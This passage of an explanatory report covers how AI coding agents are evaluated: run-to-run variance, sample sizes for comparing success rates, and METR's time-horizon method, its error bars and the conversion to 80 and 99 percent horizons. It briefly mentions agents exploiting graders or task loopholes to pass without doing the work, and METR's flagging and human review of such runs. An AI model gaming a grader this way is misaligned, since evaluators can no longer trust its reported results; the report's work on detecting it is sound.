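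| Devstral 2 | SWE-bench Verified | 63.5% | 76.2% (99.4%) | 49.1% (10.3%) |
| DeepSWE-preview | SWE-bench Verified | 34.4% | 52.9% (87.9%) | 15.5% (0.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ExpertCrowd-SWE | 26.6% | 47% (79%) | 9% (0.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExpertCrowd-SWE | 23.4% | 36% (74%) | 15% (0.1%) |

DeepSWE-preview is an open model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark. The rates for ExpertCrowd-SWE are low partly because its creators chose hard tasks, and partly because the table counts only runs that earned full marks. With partial credit, Opus scored 67.3 percent and Astra 63.7.

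In every row, retries help less and results are more consistent than the single-run rate suggests. But the agents are still far from predictable. Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but every time on only 9. Astra did so at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15. Somebody who can check several attempts might therefore prefer Opus, but Astra might be the better choice if the first attempt has to work. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on work other than fixing issues, also reports that scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all of three runs instead of at least one.

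Rabanser and colleagues are more pessimistic about consistency, which they found to be only modest in all 15 models. They score each task as (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The thirds agent would score 0.67 on this scale. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps partly because a weak agent can look consistent when it fails most tasks every time.

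A steady overall score doesn't show that a model is consistent on individual tasks either. Of the seven models in ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest benchmark score from one pass to the next, with a margin of only 0.4 points, but the most variable results within individual tasks. Its good and bad runs happened to cancel out over the suite, which doesn't help someone who has only one task to delegate.

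Bjarnason and colleagues gave an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B the same task from Django twice, with the setting that controls random word choice set to zero. The first 93 tokens were the same. Then the agent planned to "search" for a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. One run went straight to a single file and later put its edit in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other looked through a whole folder, found the right place and passed. Even at this setting, tiny differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic can change a word, and every later step depends on that word.

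### How many tasks does it take to tell 50 from 55 percent?

A success rate is an estimate from a sample of tasks, so a different sample would have given a different number. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error. One is the choice of tasks, some of which are harder than others. The other is chance in the runs at a given task. With one run at each of N unrelated tasks, and a true rate of p, the standard error covers both:

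standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

For a 50 percent success rate on 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 40 to 60 percent.

More runs per task reduce only the error that comes from chance within tasks, and for the thirds agent, two thirds of the variance comes from differences between tasks. Six runs at each of the 100 tasks would lower the standard error from 5 points to 4.2, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 4.1. An analyst who treated the 600 runs as independent would calculate a standard error of 2 points, less than half the true figure. The 600 runs give about as precise an estimate as single runs at 138 different tasks.

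At the extreme, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each combination it tested 52 times on a single coding task. That is a good way to study how much an agent's work varies, but it can't show how the agent would do on other tasks.

The standard remedy is to treat all runs at one task as a cluster when calculating the error. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, the corrected error can be more than three times the naive one. Closely related tasks should be clustered too. METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families, and Nguyen and Fithian use the family as the unit when calculating intervals for their comparisons.

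Distinguishing an agent with a 50 percent success rate from one with a 55 percent rate takes more tasks than most coding benchmarks have. If each agent attempts its own sample of tasks once, a measured difference of 5 points becomes statistically significant at about 765 tasks per agent. But even if the true difference is 5 points, the measured difference would not reach significance about half the time with that many tasks. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes about 1,560 tasks per agent. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66.

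Giving both agents the same tasks helps, because a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Wang's rule of thumb for such paired comparisons roughly halves the number of tasks needed, to about 785. Pairing cancels out the shared difficulty, so most of the remaining error usually comes from chance in the runs, and repeating runs helps much more than it does for a single agent's score. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50 percent need a gap of about 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Pairing and averaging over many runs together reduce the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

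The benefit depends on how similar the agents are. Different tasks were hard for Opus and Astra, and even with the same 100 tasks and five runs each, Vrdoljak and colleagues could not tell which agent was better. Opus scored 3.6 points higher, but the interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 9.7 points higher. The researchers advise readers not to make much of gaps below about 5 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues give far smaller requirements. They calculate that, with typical variation, two runs per agent on SWE-bench Verified are enough to detect a 5-point improvement, nine to detect 2 points, and 36 to detect 1 point. Their calculation compares agents only on those 500 tasks, so it leaves out the error from choosing the tasks. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 questions correctly. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, another 100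 questions could easily reverse their order. People who delegate work bring their own tasks, so the larger requirements apply to them.

None of these formulas covers errors that affect a whole evaluation, such as faulty graders or tight limits on computing resources. Adding tasks or runs makes the estimate more precise but does not remove these errors.

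## How does METR turn successes and failures into a time horizon?

To calculate a time horizon, METR finds out how long each task takes a person and how often an agent completes it, then fits a curve relating the two. The horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate. METR chose 50 percent mainly because it is easier to measure than a higher rate.

### The tasks

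The 2025 suite of 170 tasks consisted of 97 from HCAST, the seven research problems in RE-Bench, and 66 very short questions that METR wrote itself and called software atomic actions, or SWAA. Kwa and colleagues give five examples:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up simple facts on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
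| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trades on past data run 30 times faster, by writing custom code for a graphics chip |

An HCAST task consists of written instructions, often just a sentence or two, some starting files, and a program that scores the result. HCAST's designers aimed for realistic work and did not select tasks for being hard for AI. Its shortest tasks take about a minute, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, scored zero on HCAST. METR added the SWAA questions, which take a few seconds each, to place such early models on the same scale. METR staff wrote these questions before any model had tried them, and dropped five that more than one person got wrong. Few tasks in the suite take between 15 seconds and 4 minutes, so horizons in that range are imprecise.

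METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the suite to 228 tasks. The tasks removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR has published only about 15 percent of the suite, to keep the rest out of models' training data. In November 2026, METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

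### The human times

METR calls the people who attempt the tasks *baseliners*. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who average about five years of relevant experience. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST, they work in the same computer environment as the agents. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. It pays them a bonus for completing a task and another for being faster than other baseliners.

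METR times its shortest and longest tasks differently from the rest. The usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement, which is too much for a question that takes three seconds, so METR's own employees answered the SWAA questions in a web app with a more accurate timer. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. On RE-Bench, baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could. Each of those tasks therefore counts as eight hours long, and the score an agent has to reach is based on the baseliners' scores.

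Several people usually attempt each HCAST task, and METR combines the times of those who succeed by taking the geometric mean. For n successful times, this is the nth root of their product:

t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

If three people need 30 minutes, one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is about 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. The geometric mean is lower because the slowest person affects it less. METR prefers it because people's times on a task tend to differ by a factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes, and because it predicts agents' success better.

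Leaving out failed attempts has a larger effect than the choice of average. People succeeded in 286 of the 558 attempts that Kwa and colleagues used from HCAST and RE-Bench. Many of the failures seemed to have little to do with how hard the task was. Some baseliners lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme gave people a reason to abandon a slow task for a more promising one. But if most people fail a task and METR times only those who finish it quickly, the task's rating will be too short. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for the failed attempts would raise agents' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

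The failures also make it hard to estimate a human's own time horizon. Kwa and colleagues got about an hour and a half when they applied their method to the baseliners' results, although baseliners were paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low because of the pay scheme, and warn against comparing it directly with an agent's horizon.

Some tasks have no usable human timing because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. For these, METR relies on an estimate by a researcher, who may consult an expert. According to Nguyen and Fithian, such tasks make up 29 percent of the 2026 suite. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

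Both kinds of rating are rough. In a research note from March, METR (2026) found that about 80 percent of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and about 80 percent of estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily be a two-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found a further problem with short tasks when they watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

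### The agent's runs

Before testing a new model, METR chooses a scaffold and uses a separate set of practice tasks to find and fix obvious problems. The agent then attempts every task in the suite about eight times in the 2025 paper, or six times according to METR's current description. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have exploited the grader. Human reviewers check the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary.

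METR counts each run as either a success or a failure. Many tasks are already graded that way, but others are scored on a continuous scale, such as how much faster a program has become. For these, METR sets a threshold based on human performance. On HCAST, an agent must reach the target score that the human baseliners were given. On RE-Bench, it must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

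Converting continuous scores to passes and failures discards partial progress. When Kwa and colleagues used the continuous scores instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, was nearly two hours, about double the pass/fail figure. They think the higher figure is too high, because an agent can more easily average half marks on a task than match a person half the time.

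METR also reduces the influence of large task families, using the square-root weights described earlier. One family consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes. Each of the largest families has 20 tasks, which together have about as much influence as four or five unrelated tasks.

### Fitting the curve

METR then has two numbers for every task, the human time and the agent's success rate. It assumes that the agent's chance of success on a task is:

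p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- *p* is the predicted chance that the agent completes the task in one run.
- *t* is the task's human time.
- *h* is the agent's time horizon, in the same units as t.
- *β* (beta) is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
- *log* is the natural logarithm. It makes the step from 10 to 20 minutes count as much as the step from 10 to 20 hours.
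- *σ* (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and converts zero into exactly one half.

When a task's human time equals the horizon, log h − log t is zero, so p is 50 percent whatever the slope. The formula becomes easier to use when rewritten in terms of the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

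p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

If β is 0.8, the odds of success on a task half as long as the horizon are 2^0.8, or 1.74 to 1, which is a 64 percent chance. Each further halving of the task's length multiplies the odds by 1.74.

METR knows t for each task and must find the h and β that best fit the agent's results. The table below shows results for an invented agent that attempted each of six tasks six times. The last three columns show the formula's predictions for three possible horizons, with β set to 0.8.

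| Human time | Successes in six runs | Observed rate | If h = 16 min | If h = 32 min | If h = 64 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 100% | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| 4 minutes | 5 | 83% | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 16 minutes | 2 | 33% | 50% | 64% | 75% |
| 64 minutes | 4 | 67% | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 1 | 17% | 10% | 16% | 25% |
| 1,024 minutes | 0 | 0% | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Total successes | 18 | | 15.2 | 18.0 | 20.8 |

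The horizon is the point where a smooth curve, fitted to all the tasks together, crosses 50 percent. The observed rates don't give a single crossing point, because they fall below 50 percent at 16 minutes, rise above it at 64 minutes and fall below it again at 256. Real results are similarly uneven.

With a horizon of 16 minutes, the curve predicts about 15 successes in the 36 runs, but the agent had 18. With 64 minutes, it predicts almost 21. A horizon of 32 minutes gives the right total and comes close to the observed rates on four of the six tasks. The errors on the other two, the 16-minute and 64-minute tasks, are large but cancel out. The agent's horizon is therefore 32 minutes, although the suite contains no 32-minute task and the agent didn't succeed exactly half the time on any task.

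The slope has to fit as well. A β close to zero would predict about 50 percent on every task, which is clearly wrong for the shortest and longest ones. A β of 3 would predict a failure rate of only about 1 in 500 on the four-minute task, which the agent failed once in six runs. A computer balances these considerations by choosing the h and β that make the observed results most probable. In METR's version, it maximises this sum over all tasks:

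Σ w (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

Here S is the agent's observed success rate on a task, p is the predicted rate and w is the task's weight. A confident prediction that turns out wrong lowers the sum a lot. With equal weights, the best fit for the invented agent has h = 32 minutes and β = 0.79.

The method needs failures as well as successes. If the agent had passed all 36 runs, the results would fit any horizon far above 1,024 minutes. Until March 2026, METR's software also included a penalty that made the curves slightly too shallow. METR reports that correcting this flaw lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

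### Where the error bars come from

The invented agent's horizon depends heavily on two odd results, the hard 16-minute task and the easy 64-minute one. With two tasks like the first and none like the second, the fitted horizon would have been about 13 minutes. With two like the second and none like the first, it would have been about 77 minutes. METR therefore needs to estimate how much an agent's horizon might change with a different sample of tasks.

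It does this with a *bootstrap*, a technique that creates many imitation samples by drawing at random from the real one. Each draw is made "with replacement", so the same item can appear several times or not at all. METR's bootstrap has three levels:

1. It draws task families from the suite.
2. Within each chosen family, it draws tasks.
3. For each chosen task, it draws from the agent's runs.

METR then recalculates the weights and fits a new curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times, and the error bar covers the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons. Drawing whole families first keeps related results from counting as independent evidence, just as clustering runs does when calculating a standard error.

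The intervals are still wide. Using the January 2026 suite, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480 minutes. Models share much of this uncertainty, because an unusually easy sample of tasks would raise all their horizons. For that reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend across models than in any one model's horizon.

The bootstrap ignores uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including it widened the intervals by 14 percent. That calculation covers only random errors. If the baseliners as a group were unusually fast or slow, every horizon would shift in the same direction.

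### The link to exam scoring

METR adapted its formula from *item response theory*, a set of statistical methods for analysing exams. An examiner who knows only which students answered which questions correctly can estimate the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. A question is hard if able students get it wrong, and a student is able if they get hard questions right. In a standard version, the chance of a correct answer is:

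p = σ(β(ability − difficulty))

METR's formula has the same form, with log h as the agent's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. The main change is that METR bases difficulty on how long the task takes humans instead of estimating it from the agents' results. It also uses a separate slope for each agent, rather than for each question as in the standard version.

Using human time lets METR express ability in minutes or hours instead of on an abstract scale, and add a new agent without changing the horizons of the others. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress based on item response theory, doesn't use human times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this lets it combine many benchmarks, but its scores are harder to interpret.

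The drawback is that METR's formula gives an agent the same chance on any two tasks of equal human time, even if every agent passes one and fails the other. Nguyen and Fithian tried to combine the strengths of both approaches by estimating each task's difficulty from the agents' results, then comparing it with human time. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. A rise in an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

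### Common misreadings

METR's chart of time horizons has reached a large audience, and an article in *MIT Technology Review* called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). METR's own employees have complained about it, and Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx of its technical staff, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph".

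A two-hour time horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent can work on its own. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and can often write a program in one go. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, or run for much longer and fail.

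An agent can complete some tasks much longer than its time horizon, and it will fail some that are much shorter. The invented agent above had a horizon of 32 minutes but once completed a task of more than four hours. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and completed several tasks of over four hours. The horizon is therefore not the longest task an agent can do. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* introduces the measure in roughly those terms, though it goes on to describe the 50 percent calculation correctly.

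A two-hour time horizon describes an agent's performance on METR's task suite, which covers mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, not on everything a person can do in two hours. In follow-up work on other domains, METR found that horizons were growing exponentially there too, but from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a horizon of hours in one field might have a horizon of minutes or seconds in another.

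A model's time horizon can differ between sets of programming tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated separate horizons for SWE-bench Verified and found that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, had a horizon of 50 seconds there and more than six minutes on METR's tasks. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. Part of the difference comes from how the tasks were timed. SWE-bench Verified uses estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. When METR's baseliners attempted four tasks with estimates of under 15 minutes, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

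METR's tasks cover a limited range of subjects, and they are separate assignments with clear instructions and an automatic grader. In most jobs, people also have to deal with colleagues and customers, and often have to decide what would count as a good result. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job, and METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could replace.

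If an agent solves a thousand one-hour problems, METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't depend on one another and a thousand people could each finish one in an hour. By a *task*, METR means work that can't easily be divided this way. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

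A two-hour task may take two hours for someone new to the project, but less for a maintainer. METR's baseliners were probably more skilled than the average software engineer, but on a few issues from one of METR's own projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The gap is probably smaller for most of METR's suite, whose tasks require little background knowledge, but a maintainer comparing a job with an agent's horizon should still estimate how long the job would take a capable newcomer.

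## Why 50 percent, and what happens at 80 or 99 percent?

METR could have defined the time horizon at any success rate. It chose 50 percent because it can measure that level best with its tasks, and the choice isn't a recommendation about how reliable an agent should be in practice. At 80 percent, horizons are several times shorter. Nobody has measured horizons at 99 percent, and estimates of them depend heavily on which curve one assumes.

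### Why 50 percent is easiest to measure

Suppose an evaluator has 20 tasks of the same length. An agent with a true success rate of 50 percent will pass about ten of them, which gives a rough estimate of its rate. An agent with a 99 percent rate will probably pass all 20, but an agent with a 97 percent rate, which fails three times as often, will also pass all 20 more than half the time. To be 95 percent confident that an agent's failure rate is below 1 percent, the evaluator would need about 300 different tasks of that length and no failures. METR's 2026 suite has 228 tasks across all lengths.

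METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, partly because measuring one would require more tasks. The extra tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. Faulty tasks would be another problem. If 2 percent of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would pass only 98 percent, so its 99 percent horizon would be zero. These tasks would hardly affect the 50 percent horizon, because an agent would need to pass about 51 percent of the sound tasks instead of 50.

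Kwa and colleagues considered their data too limited for a confident estimate at 95 percent. The only other level they reported was 80 percent.

### Converting a horizon from 50 to 80 percent

METR doesn't run separate tests for the 80 percent horizon. It reads both horizons from the same logistic curve, on which the odds of success at a task of human time t are (h/t)^β. To find h_q, the task length at which the success rate is q, set the odds equal to q/(1 − q) and solve:

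(h₅₀ / h_q)^β = q / (1 − q)

h_q = h₅₀ × exp(−logit(q) / β)

Here logit(q) is the natural logarithm of the odds, q/(1 − q). At 80 percent the odds are 4, so the 80 percent horizon is the 50 percent horizon divided by 4^(1/β). The invented agent, with a 50 percent horizon of 32 minutes and a slope of 0.79, would have an 80 percent horizon of about five and a half minutes.

Estimates get worse further from 50 percent because the formula multiplies any error in 1/β by the logit of the success rate, which is zero at 50 percent, 1.4 at 80 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent.

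In the 2025 paper, the 80 percent horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50 percent ones. Both doubled at about the same pace, every 204 days at 80 percent and every 207 days at 50 percent. GPT-5's gap was in the same range. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, a factor of 5.5.

The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in February 2026. Its 50 percent horizon was almost 12 hours. Figures in a research note from March imply an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as long.

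Failures on very easy tasks may explain much of the difference. Under the logistic curve, an agent with a long horizon should almost never fail a task that takes a few seconds, so a few such failures make the fitted slope shallower. A shallower slope raises a strong model's 50 percent horizon and lowers its 80 percent horizon. METR showed this by counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

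METR also tried giving every model the same slope, which brought the gap for Opus 4.6 back to about fivefold, with a 50 percent horizon of a little over 8 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about an hour and a half. Of the curves METR compared, the common-slope version best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison between common and separate slopes, and the common slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. The tenfold gap is therefore probably due more to a noisy slope estimate than to Opus 4.6 being unusually unreliable.

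Fitting all models with a common slope fixes the ratio between their 50 and 80 percent horizons, so the fit can't show whether the two still grow at the same pace. METR continues to describe the trends as very similar. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues from a Bayesian reanalysis that the 80 percent figures are off by an order of magnitude. In METR's own comparison, reasonable alternative curves raised recent models' 80 percent horizons by up to a factor of two.

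### Extrapolating to 99 percent

If the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, then 4^(1/β) = 5, so 1/β is about 1.161. At 99 percent, the odds of success are 99 to 1, and 99^1.161 is about 207, so the 99 percent horizon is about 1/207 of the 50 percent horizon. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, that would be about three and a half minutes.

A small change in the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons makes a large difference at 99 percent. A fourfold gap at 80 percent implies a 99-fold gap at 99 percent, and a sixfold gap implies a gap of about 380-fold. With the tenfold gap that METR's separate slopes gave for Opus 4.6, the 12-hour horizon at 50 percent would shrink to about 20 seconds at 99 percent.

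Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose a task is a series of steps, any one of which can ruin the whole, and the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work then has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general:

p = 2^(−t/h)

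The 50 percent horizon h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay, because every additional h of task length halves the chance of success. Solving for the length at which the success rate is q gives:

h_q = h × log₂(1/q)

That makes the 80 percent horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon 1/69 as long. If the 50 percent horizon is 12 hours, the 99 percent horizon is about ten minutes.

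Ord drew his curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, though better for some agents than for others. He did not run a formal statistical comparison, but said that someone should. His curve needs one number per agent instead of the two in METR's. It would also explain why the 50 and 80 percent horizons grew together, since halving the failure rate per minute doubles the horizon at every success level.

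METR's human baseliners didn't fit the half-life curve. They succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks, so their success rate should have fallen to about 6 percent on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes. He also noted that a mixture of strong and weak baseliners would produce the same pattern, even if each had a constant failure rate. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce it in an agent's results.

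Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds a second number, κ (kappa), to Ord's formula:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's curve. If κ is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord that failure rates decline this way. On tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon, agents would then do better than his original model predicts. They would do worse on shorter tasks, so his ten-minute estimate would be too high.

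The evidence doesn't clearly favour the Weibull curve over the logistic one. In METR's tests on held-out task families, the two curves predicted about equally well. The table converts a 12-hour horizon with all three curves. In the last two columns, the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent one, which for the Weibull curve means a κ of about 0.7.

| Success rate | Half-life curve | Logistic curve | Weibull curve |
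|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 2 h 24 min | 2 h 24 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 56 min | 50 min |
| 95% | 53 min | 24 min | 18 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 3.5 min | 1.8 min |
| 99.9% | 1 min | 14 seconds | 4 seconds |

The logistic and Weibull curves agree at 50 and 80 percent, the two levels METR reports, but differ by a factor of two at 99 percent. Better data at those two levels would not settle which curve is right. That would take many more results on tasks of a few minutes, and METR's suite has few such tasks. The 3.5- and 10-minute estimates also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, whereas all three curves assume that success rates fall steadily as tasks get longer.

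An agent may also fail a small share of tasks however short they are. METR tried capping its curve at 99.5 percent because research suggested that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. An agent whose success rate never exceeds 98 percent would have no 99 percent horizon. Estimates of 99 percent horizons are therefore guesses about what a better test would find, but they suggest that an agent with a horizon of half a day would succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of minutes or less.

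### Does task length matter as much outside software?

All these conversions depend on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and METR's slope comes mostly from software tasks. Results can be quite different in other fields. METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a weak relationship in video understanding between how long tasks take humans and how often AI succeeds at them.

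In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) examined the relationship across most of the US job market. They started with the US Department of Labor's list of work tasks and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. They used GPT-5 to turn these tasks into self-contained assignments of about 150 words, then collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

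People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The data consist of 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

Sixty percent of the answers scored at least 7, and task length made little difference. If the success rate was 60 percent at one task length, the predicted rate for tasks ten times as long was about 53 percent. In METR's data, Mertens and colleagues found a slope four times as steep, which would lower the rate from 60 percent to about 34 percent for the same increase in length. Computer and mathematical jobs had nearly the same shallow slope as the full sample, so the difference doesn't come simply from including other occupations. In half of the 22 job families, the researchers found no statistically significant decline as tasks got longer.

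When the slope is shallow, the horizons for different success rates are far apart. By mid-2024, the best models succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that take people an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded at more than 70 percent. Yet their 80 percent horizon never exceeded about five minutes. On the curve for all models together, the conversion formula puts the 50 and 80 percent horizons more than 100,000 times apart. When task length has so little connection to success, a time horizon is of little use for predicting which tasks a model can do.

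Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the disagreement with METR. Removing METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope. Errors in the human times could explain the gap only if they were typically as large as a factor of 5.5. Most individual models had shallow slopes too. The researchers think the kind of task is a more likely explanation. METR's tasks often have one correct result, which a single bug can spoil, while a report or a plan can be acceptable despite several weaknesses.

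The format of the assignments may also have contributed. The prompt for a "20-hour" assignment contained all the necessary information, and a model could answer in a few paragraphs. It didn't have to gather information, edit files or deal with other people over several days, and mistakes can accumulate in those parts of a long job. The results are good evidence about single written answers but weaker evidence about agents that carry out long projects.

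Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will complete most such tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 percent of the time. They regard this projection, which assumes AI keeps improving at its recent pace, as an upper bound.

### Is 50 percent too low?

In May 2026, METR published a time horizon of about 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Some commentators reacted with alarm, and one worried that the model had "broken" the chart by solving nearly all of METR's tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that 50 percent is an arbitrary and low bar. He argued that generative AI's main problem is unreliability, which a chart of 50 percent success doesn't address. He pointed out that the same tasks leave much more room for improvement at 80 or 95 percent, and that nobody has data showing whether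 progress at 95 or 99 percent follows the same curve. Epoch AI also lists reliability among the reasons many real tasks shorter than an hour haven't been automated.

Marcus is right about work that nobody checks. A company that sends an agent's output straight to customers can't accept failure half the time. A developer who reviews each result and discards the bad ones may still gain a lot from the same agent, as a reader commented under Marcus's essay. The success rate a person needs depends on how much effort checking takes and how much damage mistakes do, so no single threshold would suit everyone.

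The case for 50 percent is that METR uses it to compare models. If all models have the same slope, moving the threshold to 80 or 99 percent divides every horizon by the same number, so the ranking of the models and the doubling time don't change. The evidence for a common slope is fairly good at 80 percent, where METR has data and found nearly the same growth as at 50 percent. At 99 percent, METR only expects a similar trend, and Marcus's objection still applies.

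His point about room for improvement is also partly right. If the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent corresponds to about three hours at 80 percent, well within the range of METR's tasks. But METR reads both horizons from one curve, so a shortage of very long tasks makes the curve's slope, and therefore the 80 percent figure, less certain.

If horizons double every 207 days, they grow fivefold in about 16 months, so the best agents would reach 80 percent on tasks of a given length about 16 months after reaching 50 percent. They would reach 99 percent about three and a half years after reaching 50 percent on the half-life curve, and about four and a half years after on the logistic one. Faster doubling would shorten all these delays.

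Another proposal replaces the fixed threshold with the human success rate. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task length at which a model succeeds more often than METR's human baseliners did. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period.

That comparison probably favors the models, because METR's pay scheme made the baseliners look less reliable than they were. The faster growth also arises partly because the horizon is the point where the human and AI curves cross. When the two curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in one moves that point a long way.

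## How fast has the time horizon grown, and how far can the latest figures be trusted?

The longest time horizon among AI models rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about a work week in 2026. It doubled roughly every seven months on average from 2019 to 2025, and every three or four months more recently. The evidence for rapid growth is much stronger than the evidence for any one recent figure, because most errors in timing tasks raise or lower all the horizons together.

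### The record since 2019

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
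| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
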